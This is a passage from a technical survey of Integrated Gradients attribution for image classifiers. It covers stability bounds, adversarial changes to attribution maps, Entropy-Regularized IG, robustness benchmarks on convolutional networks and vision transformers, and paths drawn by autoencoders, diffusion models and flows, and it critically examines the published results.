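A similar limit holds for IG. Suppose that no partial derivative is larger than $M$, and that moving the picture by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$. The attribution of pixel $i$ is $x_i-x'_i$ times the average gradient along the path. The movement changes the first factor by at most $d$, which contributes at most $Md$. It also shifts the point at position $\alpha$ on the path by $\alpha d$, so the average gradient changes by at most $\tfrac12Ld$. If $r_i$ is the range of values that the pixel can take, then

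$$|\Delta\,\mathrm{IG}_i| \le \left(M+\tfrac12\,r_i L\right)d ,$$

which is the bound that Lundstrom and colleagues prove for networks with smooth gradients.

Both results apply to the example, because $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. With softplus in place of the ReLU, moving the input from $(1.01,\,1)$ to $(1,\,1.01)$ has this effect on the credit for $x_1$:

| $\beta$ | Credit before | Credit after | Change | Limit from the bound |
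|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.518 | 0.488 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.626 | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.371 |
| 1,000 | 0.940 | 0.069 | 0.871 | 3.59 |
| ReLU | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | none |

Averaging gradients along the path can keep IG stable despite a kink. The function $\max(2x_1-0.5,\;x_2)$ has the same kind of kink as the plain max. When $x_1$ rises from 0.74 to 0.76 with $x_2=1$, the gradient at the input flips from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$. But IG changes only from $(0,1)$ to $(0.06,\,0.96)$, because $x_2$ is still the larger term along most of the path. IG is less stable for the plain max because the path from black runs alongside the kink for its whole length.

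The same thing happens in any ReLU network without bias terms. Scaling the image in such a network scales the output by the same factor, so the path from an all-zero image stays inside a single linear region. The gradients along the path are therefore identical, so averaging them smooths nothing, and IG equals the pixel values times the gradient at the image. Most networks have bias terms, and their paths cross many boundaries between linear regions, so IG should be steadier than the plain gradient for them, though the bound above doesn't guarantee this.

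### Changes chosen to move the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) were the first to show that changes to an image too small to see can drastically alter gradient-based explanations of image classifiers without changing the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues then traced the effect to curvature.

Myana and colleagues have since measured how much such a search can change IG maps on six ImageNet networks. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.1, and the search kept only changes that preserved the predicted class. On ResNet101, the search changed the median image's IG map by 2.04, while the max-sensitivity from 50 random draws of noise of the same size was 0.69. On the other five networks, the search produced changes of 1.17 to 1.76, compared with 0.35 to 0.90 for random noise. Random draws therefore understate the worst case by a factor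 of roughly two to four.

Another measure, relative input stability, divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the picture. It is the better guide to what a reader would see, because it does not depend on the overall size of the attributions. For IG on ResNet101, it was 30 with random noise and 117 with the search. At a ratio of 117, changing the picture by 1% of its length changes the map by 117% of the map's length.

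These searches find changes to the image that camera noise would almost never produce. Such changes matter most when someone has a reason to mislead, such as a developer who wants a biased model to pass an audit of its attribution maps.

### Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients

Myana and colleagues propose a repair, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG). It keeps IG's straight path but changes how each step's credit is shared out. If the output changes by $\delta_k$ at step $k$, pixel $i$ receives $w_i\delta_k$, where the weights add up to 1. IDGI makes the weights proportional to the squared gradients $g_i^2$, so a sudden spike in one gradient passes straight into the map. ERIG looks for the most even weights, meaning those with the highest entropy, for which the weighted average of $g_i^2$ still reaches a set level. The solution is a softmax:

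$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much credit a large gradient can shift to its pixel. It can differ at each point of the path, but Myana and colleagues use a constant and recommend $\tau=3$ after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

In the earlier step, the gradient is $(3,4)$ and the output rises by 1. IDGI gives $(0.36,\,0.64)$ for this step, while ERIG gives $(0.09,\,0.91)$ at $\tau=3$ and $(0.48,\,0.52)$ at $\tau=100$.

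Their main theorem bounds the change in the map when the picture moves by a small $\eta$. Part of the change arises because the output now rises by different amounts along the path, and part because the weights shift. Let $L_f$ limit how fast the output changes, $L_g$ how fast the gradient changes, and $|\Gamma|$ be the length of the path. Leaving out terms in $\|\eta\|^2$,

$$\|\Delta\mathrm{ERIG}\| \le \left(L_f+\tfrac12L_g|\Gamma|\right)\|\eta\|\;+\;\frac{L_f^2L_g|\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\| .$$

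Only the second term depends on $\tau$, and it shrinks as the temperature rises.

The theorem explains the temperature's effect, but it does not show that ERIG is more stable than IG. The reasoning behind Lundstrom and colleagues' bound shows that the change in a whole IG map is at most the first term of the theorem's bound, so the guarantee for ERIG is always weaker. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks directly, because their gradients are discontinuous. Myana and colleagues instead apply it to a smoothed copy of the network, but $L_g$ can grow without limit as the copy approaches the original.

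For the max function, ERIG with $\tau=3$ returns $(0.588,\,0.422)$ at $(1.01,\,1)$ and the same two numbers in the opposite order at $(1,\,1.01)$. The jump in each attribution has fallen from 1.01 to 0.17, but it does not vanish as the two inputs approach each other. Reducing it to 0.01 would require a temperature of about 50, at which the two inputs get almost equal credit.

### What the extra stability consists of

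Across eleven networks, ERIG's stability scores were on average about 47 times better than those of the next-best method. On the six ImageNet networks, the next-best method was IDGI on max-sensitivity and Blur IG on relative stability; lower scores are better on both measures. On fidelity, ERIG led by only 0.44% on average for ImageNet and trailed the strongest method by 0.40% on photographs of pets.

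| Network | Max-sensitivity: IG | Next best | ERIG | Relative stability: IG | Next best | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.0100 | 0.000086 | 30.3 | 12.5 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.0040 | 0.000067 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 1.27 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.0051 | 0.00010 | 23.1 | 9.9 | 2.20 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.0093 | 0.00030 | 20.6 | 7.1 | 4.95 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.0053 | 0.000067 | 134.2 | 11.7 | 1.60 |
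| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.0078 | 0.000039 | 42.1 | 9.6 | 0.76 |

On average, ERIG beats the next-best method by a factor of about 90 on max-sensitivity and about 7 on relative stability. The average of 47 combines these two measures with a third, max-sensitivity divided by the size of the noise, so the average counts the overall size of the attributions twice. A factor of 7 is still a large gain, but ERIG does not improve relative stability in every case. For a vision transformer trained on the pet photographs, its relative stability was 26.0, the worst of the six methods tested, while IG scored 10.2.

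ERIG's attributions are small because the softmax never gives a pixel zero weight. Consider the model $F=x_1$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$. The gradient is $(1,0)$, and at $\tau=3$ the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, so $x_2$ gets 42% of the credit. This breaks the dummy axiom, and the problem gets much worse with more inputs. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the model used only one of them, with a gradient of 1, that value would get about 0.001% of the credit and the rest would go to the unused values. The gradient would have to be about 6 for the one relevant value to get half.

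Insertion and deletion scores cannot detect this. The relevant value has 1.4 times the weight of each ignored value, so it still ranks first, and deleting it removes the whole score at once. Raising the temperature never changes the order of the weights within a step, so it can make the attributions far more even and stable with little effect on a test that uses only their order.

As the temperature $\tau$ rises further, every pixel's weight approaches $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so the map becomes a uniform grey that changes only when the output does. Like the constant maps described earlier, it is stable but uninformative. In the experiments, noise in the maps fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while fidelity and agreement with the marked objects peaked at intermediate values. Myana and colleagues chose $\tau=3$ as a compromise and warn that low noise and high stability do not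 guarantee faithfulness.

It is hard to tell from a picture how close to uniform the maps are at $\tau=3$, because plotting software stretches even tiny differences over the full range of colours. The published scores allow a rough check. If $n$ attributions add up to $s$, their length is at least $s/\sqrt n$, and only a uniform map is that short. With 150,528 values, a uniform map that adds up to 0.5 has a length of 0.0013. On ResNet101, max-sensitivity measures the change in ERIG's map, and relative stability measures the same change in proportion to the map. Together they imply a typical length of about 0.001 for ERIG's maps, against a few tenths for IG's, which suggests that ERIG's maps are nearly uniform. But Myana and colleagues measured the weights on 100 photographs and found them as concentrated as IDGI's wherever the output was changing quickly. The two results are hard to reconcile,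 and publishing the unscaled attributions for a few photographs would settle how uniform the maps are.

The choice of $\tau$ also depends on the pixel units. If pixels are stored on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every gradient becomes 255 times smaller. A gradient that was 1 then raises a pixel's weight by only about one part in 200,000, so the map is practically uniform. This change of scale does not affect IG.

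Like IDGI, ERIG ignores the sign of each gradient. For $F=x_1-x_2$ at $(1,\,0.5)$ with a zero baseline, IG returns $(1,-0.5)$ and ERIG returns $(0.25,\,0.25)$, so the input that lowers the output gets positive credit. Myana and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each weight by the sign of its gradient. On ResNet101, its overlap with the marked objects rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but the insertion score fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and max-sensitivity became about 50 times worse. A slight change in the image can flip the sign of a gradient near zero, so ERIG is stable partly because it discards the sign, which IG keeps.

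### Rotation, brightness and compression

Cameras and software alter photographs in ways that a small radius of noise does not cover. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested five such changes:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- an increase in brightness by half
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15
- JPEG compression at quality 40

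They compared the maps before and after each change, but only if the network's top class stayed the same. Without this filter, up to 99% of their comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions.

The benchmark used four networks trained on ImageNet and three collections of pictures. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced the last layer with a new one for 80 classes and did no further training, so the predictions seem to come from an untrained layer. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged the 32-by-32-pixel pictures sevenfold and kept the thousand ImageNet labels. Shifting, brightening and JPEG compression preserved fewer than 1% of predictions on these two collections. A network trained for its task should preserve far more, so discarding pairs whose prediction changes is right in principle but would normally remove many fewer of them.

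The retention figures also conflict. The highest rates given for the five changes are 88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%, which average 40.8%. No collection could have a higher average than that, yet the one reported for ImageNet is 63.3%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that every experimental condition retained at least 553 pairs, but 0.6% of their 40,000 ImageNet pictures is only 240, so it is unclear how many pairs some of the averages are based on.

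The table below shows the average scores for the ImageNet pairs that passed the filter. The benchmark rescales rank correlations to run from 0 to 1, which makes them look higher, so the table gives them on their original scale. It gives the overlap of the 100 highest values as an approximate count.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Shared values among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11 |
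| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13 |

GradientSHAP is a randomised relative of IG. Both methods' maps stay fairly similar in structure but keep almost none of their top values, and IG's rank correlation of 0.21 means that most of its ordering was lost. An SSIM of 0.71 is compatible with these changes, because two speckled maps can have similar average brightness and contrast even when their bright specks are in different places.

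Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every network and dataset. It computes one value for each cell of a coarse grid, often seven by seven, and enlarges the result, so a change of a few pixels has little effect on the map. Averaging IG's attributions over cells of the same size before comparing the maps would show how much of Grad-CAM's advantage is due to coarseness alone.

Averaged over IG, GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM, the combined stability score was 0.497 for rotations and shifts, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. But they did not rotate the maps back before comparing them, so a map that correctly rotated with the object counted as changed. The lower score for geometric changes therefore reflects both instability and correct behaviour. Since almost no shifted images passed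 the filter, and few brightened ones did on two of the datasets, the comparison is mostly between rotation and noise, as they acknowledge.

The filter checks only whether the top class stays the same. An image can still pass if the model's confidence drops from 95% to 40%, although a faithful attribution map should change with the confidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a possible extension.

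### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers developed many attribution methods on convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches and let the patches exchange information, in some designs across the whole picture and in others only within windows. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. IG obtained these scores:

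| Network | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | MuFidelity (higher is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.887 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.110 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Swin-B | 1.114 | 0.046 | 0.079 |
| PVT-v2 | 1.085 | 0.078 | 0.213 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.211 | 0.041 | $-0.056$ |
| MobileViT | 0.858 | $-0.011$ | 0.011 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.913 | $-0.047$ | 0.076 |
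| EfficientViT-B2 | 1.745 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

IG was not consistently better or worse on transformers. Its max-sensitivity varied by a factor of two across the eight networks, much less than that of some other methods. For example, the max-sensitivity of Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was 0.17 on PVT-v2 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. But IG was never among the most stable methods. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the results, scored between 0.19 and 0.44. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, was more stable than IG on every network, as it was in the tests of Myana and colleagues.

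These scores come from only three noisy copies of each photograph and a single random seed, so they probably fall far below the worst-case values. Nishankar and colleagues also took absolute values and rescaled every map to the range 0 to 1. The rescaling removes the advantage a method gets from small attributions, so this would be a useful test of ERIG, which the benchmark did not include.

Taking absolute values is less suitable for measuring fidelity. A pixel that counts against the class should reduce the sums that MuFidelity uses, but its absolute value increases them. This puts IG at a disadvantage against Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values.

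The benchmark shows that other methods are steadier than IG, but its fidelity scores are too weak to show whether they are more faithful. Nishankar and colleagues computed MuFidelity from 20 subsets per picture, each with 224 of more than 150,000 values. The scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.23, as expected from correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. Averaging over 1,000 pictures should reduce the chance variation to about 0.007, so IG's averages of 0.078 on PVT-v2 and $-0.047$ on EfficientViT-B1 are probably not due to chance. But the averages are small and differ in sign between networks, and the methods did not differ significantly in a statistical test ($p=0.57$). The faithfulness estimate, which removes 448 values at a time, separated the methods slightly better, though not significantly after correction for multiple tests.

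The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for transformers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found IG more stable on ViT-B/16 than on their three convolutional networks, while Nishankar and colleagues found it less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. The benchmarks used different perturbations and measures, and either difference could explain the conflict. The implementation mattered even more for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues reported a max-sensitivity of 1.94 in their main results, worse than IG's, but 0.27 when they repeated the test on 100 photographs with their own minimal version of Grad-CAM. They warn that the score depends on the software and on the layer the map comes from.

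Therefore, no single stability score holds for every explanation of a network. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found the same when they compared maps for the same chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning the networks. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. They ask developers who submit a medical system for approval to name the attribution method behind any claim that its explanations are stable. For IG, such a claim would also need to state the baseline, the kind and size of the changes to the image, and the share of predictions that stayed the same.

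## A controlled test of paths drawn by generative models

Guided IG, Blur IG and the other repairs described earlier change the path according to a fixed rule. Some researchers instead produce the path with a generative model, a neural network trained to produce realistic pictures. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels are related, and researchers think of this part as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. They argue that training constrains the classifier's scores on this surface but barely constrains its gradients elsewhere. A straight line from a black image to a photograph may leave the surface, and IG then adds up these poorly constrained gradients.

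Suppose that every natural picture consists of two equally bright pixels, and that the classifier computes

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 5(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

The last term is zero on every natural picture. A path from black to $(1,1)$ that keeps the pixels equal gives the map $(1,1)$. A path that raises $x_1$ first goes through the unnatural picture $(1,0)$, where the last term is not zero, so it gives $(6,-4)$.

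Keeping the path on the surface does not always help. If the extra term is $5(x_1-x_2)$, it is again zero on every natural picture, but the map is $(6,-4)$ even when the pixels stay equal along the path. Training constrains how the score changes along the surface, but a pixel's partial derivative also depends on the slope in directions that leave the surface.

### Paths through a compressed code

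Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, draw the path with a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder $g$ turns a code back into a picture. They encode the baseline and the photograph, then look for the curve $z(\alpha)$ between the two codes that minimises

$$E = \frac12\int_0^1 \left\|\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,g(z(\alpha))\right\|^2 d\alpha .$$

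This is the shortest path along the surface of images that the decoder can produce. Manifold IG is the ordinary path integral along the decoded images.

On photographs of pets, Manifold IG had a max-sensitivity of 0.17 and an infidelity score of 1.86, compared with 0.87 and 7.65 for IG. On flowers, the scores were 0.21 and 3.46, compared with 0.74 and 15.26. Zaher and colleagues also altered photographs so that IG's map would resemble the map of a different photograph. With ResNet-18 on pets, the SSIM between the maps before and after this attack was 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.48 for IG.

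These gains are hard to credit to the shape of the path. The attack targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target their own method. An encoder also tends to discard slight changes to a picture, so any path built from its codes should be steadier. The natural control is Enhanced IG (EIG), which draws a straight line between the two codes, but Zaher and colleagues include it only in their visual comparison, not in their tables. They trained their classifiers on pictures reconstructed by the VAE, so the results may not carry over to a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. The black baseline lies near the learned surface only because they added black and white images to the VAE's training set.

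Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, combine latent codes with Guided IG. They object that Guided IG moves individual pixels, whereas in natural pictures neighbouring pixels change together. Their method, MA-GIG, works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph, and start at the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code and compute how sensitive the classifier's score is to each number in the code.
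3. Move the 5% of numbers with the smallest gradients towards their values in the photograph's code.
4. Repeat, then compute the path integral along the decoded pictures, with the real baseline and photograph at the two ends.

The decoded path provably stays on the data manifold if the autoencoder is perfect, but no real autoencoder is. The table gives differences between insertion and deletion scores on 370 to 500 photographs per dataset.

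| Photographs and classifier | IG | EIG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | MA-GIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet-18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.346 |
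| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.328 |

(The printed definition of this measure compares two identical pictures and would always give zero, but the published values equal insertion minus deletion.)

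MA-GIG beat IG and Guided IG in every row. Of the eight methods tested, only one scored higher than MA-GIG in any row, on pets with VGG16. But following the surface was not enough by itself, since EIG scored below IG in all nine rows and Manifold IG did so in eight. The comparison does not fully test Manifold IG, because Kim and colleagues optimised its curve for only two small steps, which may have left it close to EIG's straight line between the codes.

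The choice of VAE also affects the result. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the VAE that reconstructed pictures most accurately gave MA-GIG its lowest score, 0.233, while three others gave scores between 0.254 and 0.264. A user who wants the path closest to real photographs therefore can't pick the VAE by its reconstruction error.

### Paths that start from noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Two attribution methods, DDPath and DiffIG, use such models to generate their paths. Kavak and Wachinger criticise both in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* and count them among the methods that report large gains over IG with a black baseline.

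DDPath removes noise while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the predicted class. According to Kavak and Wachinger, nothing guarantees that the path ends at the photograph. The published algorithm also averages the gradients without multiplying them by the changes in pixel values along the path, so its attributions do not satisfy completeness. For the one-input model $f(x)=x$ with baseline 0 and input $\tfrac12$, it returns 1 instead of $\tfrac12$.

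DiffIG trains a diffusion model to produce stick-breaking paths in a VAE's latent space, and steers it towards paths with a high predicted difference between insertion and deletion scores. That difference is also the main measure in its evaluation. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the method keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without steering. On pets with VGG16, for example, the score fell only from 0.639 to 0.633. Averaging more paths helped much more than steering, and using only the path with the best prediction did clearly worse than averaging. On MuFidelity, computed from absolute attributions, DiffIG scored $-0.0025$.

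The rectified flows of Zhang and colleagues, discussed earlier, also connect a photograph to noise. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with zeros gave a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.456 for the flow, 0.670 for IG and 0.444 for a path from a diffusion model. On portraits of celebrities, the scores were 0.184, 0.188 and 0.175, respectively. The standard deviations were about 0.3 on the portraits and almost 1 on CIFAR-10, so these averages are a poor guide to the score for an individual picture. Zhang and colleagues call the flow's deletion scores "competitive" and do not claim that transport is the best choice for every purpose. They aimed to choose the path without using the gradients of the classifier being explained.

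### Separating the baseline from the bend

Replacing IG with a path from noise changes two things at once, the baseline and the shape of the path. Kavak and Wachinger separate them by writing every path as a straight line plus a deviation $\xi$:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x-x') + \xi(\alpha), \qquad \xi(0)=\xi(1)=0 .$$

Completeness fixes the total attribution at $F(x)-F(x')$ for every path between the same two images, so if bending the path raises the attribution of some pixels, it must lower that of others by the same total amount. Changing the baseline can also change the total.

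With two inputs, changing the path moves credit between them by an amount equal to the integral of $\partial^2F/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the area between the old and new paths. For $x_1x_2$ this derivative is 1 everywhere, which is why areas in the unit square gave the attributions earlier. If the inputs do not interact, the derivative is zero and no credit moves.

The shape of the path still matters despite this proof, because the same total can be divided among the pixels well or badly. An experiment is needed to show whether learned bends improve the division.

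For an ideal transport flow, however, there is no bend to test. Such a flow pairs noise images with photographs so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. With noise at 0 and 1 and pictures at 2 and 3, sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 costs $4+4=8$, while the crossed pairs cost $9+1=10$. Once a pair is fixed, let $D=x-x'$. The squared speed along the path adds up to

$$\int_0^1 \|D+\xi'(\alpha)\|^2\,d\alpha = \|D\|^2 + \int_0^1\|\xi'(\alpha)\|^2\,d\alpha ,$$

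where $\xi'$ is the rate at which the deviation changes. The cross term vanishes because the deviation starts and ends at zero. Any bend adds to the cost, so the cheapest path is straight, and the attribution is ordinary IG from the paired noise image. Zhang and colleagues state the same result in their own paper.

The quantity on the left is the kinetic action they use to compare flows. It also increases if a path covers the straight line at an uneven speed. For instance, moving to position $\alpha^2$ at time $\alpha$ raises it by a third without changing the map. So a lower action doesn't necessarily mean a different or better explanation.

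Trained flows only approximate the ideal. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' paths were on average 2.3% longer than the straight line between their ends. A path of that length can still stray from the line by up to 11% of the distance between the ends, so its bend could matter. They tested this by drawing a straight line between the same noise image and photograph:

| Baseline and path | Deletion, black | Deletion, blurred | Insertion |
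|---|---|---|---|
| Usual IG baseline, straight | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Noise image from the flow, learned path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Noise image from the flow, straight | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

The straight line from the noise image had better deletion scores than the learned path and achieved 86% of the learned path's gain in insertion. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many images they used in the control or give margins of error, so the small differences between the last two rows may be due to chance. They conclude that bending the path gives no consistent advantage and that the choice of baseline contributes to the improvement.

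### The controlled comparison

Kavak and Wachinger ran a larger version of this test. They compared fifteen methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers. For each set they used two classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2. Five of their nine measures concern fidelity: insertion, deletion, MuFidelity, Spearman monotonicity and the faithfulness estimate. Three others compare the map with the object's location, where the dataset marks it, and the last tests whether the map changes when a different class is explained. MuFidelity used 100 random subsets, each with 5% of the pixel values, and Spearman monotonicity used 48 groups of 3,136 values.

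They drew learned paths with two generators. PixelDiT is a recent flow model with fairly straight paths, and the other is an older diffusion model from OpenAI with more curved ones. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, the baseline is the noise image recovered from the photograph. For each generator, they compared four versions:

- the learned path from the recovered noise image to the photograph
- a straight line between the same two images
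- a straight line to the photograph from the noise image recovered for another photograph
- a straight line from random Gaussian noise, with values outside the pixel range clipped to black or white, which needs no generator

Each comparison gives 48 tests, corrected for multiple testing. The table counts the tests in which the simpler version was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

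| Comparison | Diffusion model | PixelDiT |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line instead of the learned path | 33 / 12 / 3 | 10 / 25 / 13 |
| Another photograph's noise instead of its own | 17 / 28 / 3 | 16 / 28 / 4 |
| Random noise and a straight line instead of the learned path | 40 / 8 / 0 | 23 / 20 / 5 |

The diffusion model's bends were harmful. Straightening its paths improved insertion, deletion and MuFidelity for all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

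The PixelDiT result is less favourable to straight lines than Kavak and Wachinger's summary suggests. They note that 35 of the 48 tests favoured the straight line or found no difference, but the same way of counting gives 38 for the learned path. On the five fidelity measures, the straight line won none of the 30 tests and lost 11, including all six for Spearman monotonicity. Its ten wins all came from the tests of location and class. The bends in PixelDiT's paths therefore seem to improve fidelity slightly, mostly on one measure.

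The evidence against pairing each photograph with its own noise image is clearer. Swapping the noise images between photographs improved the deletion score in all twelve tests. This could be because a recovered noise image keeps traces of its own photograph, although the experiment does not test for them. Kavak and Wachinger regard the idea that pairing improves attributions as refuted. They acknowledge that finding no difference between two versions does not prove they are equal, but pairing rarely helped and often hurt.

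These are the average scores over the six combinations:

| Method | MuFidelity | Spearman monotonicity | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.0244 | 0.2027 | 0.2769 | 0.2636 |
| Diffusion model, learned path | 0.0291 | 0.2311 | 0.3203 | 0.1555 |
| Diffusion model, straightened | 0.0669 | 0.2296 | 0.3335 | 0.1367 |
| PixelDiT, learned path | 0.0740 | 0.2768 | 0.3351 | 0.1364 |
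| PixelDiT, straightened | 0.0683 | 0.2414 | 0.3328 | 0.1370 |
| One Gaussian baseline | 0.0735 | 0.2449 | 0.3474 | 0.1269 |
| Sixteen Gaussian baselines, averaged | 0.2070 | 0.3583 | 0.4578 | 0.0901 |

IG starting from a single random noise image does about as well as the PixelDiT flow on MuFidelity, slightly better on insertion and deletion, and worse on Spearman monotonicity. Most of the flow's advantage over ordinary IG therefore comes from starting at noise rather than black.

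Some individual results don't follow the averages. For example, on flowers with ResNet-50, IG with a black baseline had a Spearman monotonicity of 0.5234, compared with 0.4721 for the PixelDiT flow, 0.4024 for one Gaussian baseline and 0.5207 for sixteen.

The design of the tests also favours noise baselines over black ones. Kavak and Wachinger replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is close to mid-grey, so that the test would not share IG's black baseline. But the Gaussian noise is also mid-grey on average. With pixel values scaled from $-1$ to 1, averaging over this noise gives a pixel in a linear model the credit $w_ix_i$, which is exactly how much the score falls when the pixel is painted mid-grey. IG from black instead gives $w_i(x_i+1)$. This bias affects the comparison with black much more than the comparison with the flows, which also start from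 noise.

The experiment did not include a uniform grey baseline, which would have been an easy control to add. The closest method tested was the gradient at the photograph multiplied by the pixel values, which on this scale is a one-step IG sum from mid-grey. It had the highest Spearman monotonicity (0.3747) of any method tested on all six combinations, but its deletion score (0.1989) was worse than those of both flows. Part of the improvement over a black baseline may therefore not require noise.

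### The price of sixteen baselines

Averaging over sixteen noise images gave the best mean score on seven of the nine measures and the second best on the other two. It needs 1,616 gradients, sixteen times the 101 needed for a single baseline. The PixelDiT flow needs 101 gradients and 200 evaluations of the generator, so which method is slower depends on the sizes of the classifier and the generator. The sixteen-baseline result shows that averaging is worth the extra computation, but the fair comparison for a single learned path is a single noise image, which needs the same number of gradients.

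The advantage of extra baselines over extra stick-breaking paths, mentioned earlier, held in 40 of 48 tests at this larger budget and reversed in one. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that the design of the path is "overrated". Yet averaging nine short stick-breaking paths from one noise image, with 108 gradients in total, also helped. It scored 0.3984 on insertion and 0.1144 on deletion, both better than one straight line with 101 gradients, though its MuFidelity was lower, at 0.0523. Kavak and Wachinger did not test the obvious alternative with a similar number of gradients, which is to use several noise images with only a few steps each.

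Random baselines also bring back inconsistency. About 16% of the values in each clipped noise image are exactly black, so a different set of black pixels receives no credit with each draw. The MuFidelity scores allow a rough estimate of how much a map depends on the draw, assuming that attributions are the sum of a fixed part and an independent random part for each baseline, and that only the fixed part is related to the drops in score. The rise in MuFidelity from 0.0735 with one baseline to 0.2070 with sixteen then implies that the random part makes up about 93% of the variance in a single-baseline map. Two such maps of the same photograph would have a correlation of about 0.07, and two averages over sixteen baselines about 0.54. Under the same assumptions, MuFidelity would reach only about 0.28 even with unlimited averaging.

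Kavak and Wachinger left out max-sensitivity and did not compare repeated runs, so their results do not test the stability that Zaher and colleagues claim for learned paths or the agreement between runs that Zhang and colleagues measured. A straight line from random noise meets Zhang and colleagues' aim of choosing a path without the classifier's gradients, and it needs no generator. The trained flow's remaining advantage is the repeatability described earlier.

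### Latent paths remain untested

Kavak and Wachinger did not test Manifold IG or MA-GIG. Their proof about ideal transport does not apply to these methods either, because the shortest path along a curved surface of decoded images is usually not a straight line in pixel space.

Part of the control already exists for MA-GIG. Its path starts at the same baseline as IG's and ends at the same photograph, so the straight path between its endpoints is IG's. MA-GIG's nine wins over IG in the table above are therefore evidence that bending the path can improve the ranking of pixels when the endpoints stay fixed.

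The reason for the improvement is still unclear. Decoded pictures can move a pixel away from its baseline value and back, so MA-GIG, unlike IG, can credit pixels that match the baseline. A better baseline might bring the same benefit without a VAE. One could test this by running IG from averaged Gaussian noise on Kim and colleagues' photographs, with the same number of classifier gradients as MA-GIG, and comparing the two methods on MuFidelity, insertion and deletion.

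## Faithfulness measures that contradict one another

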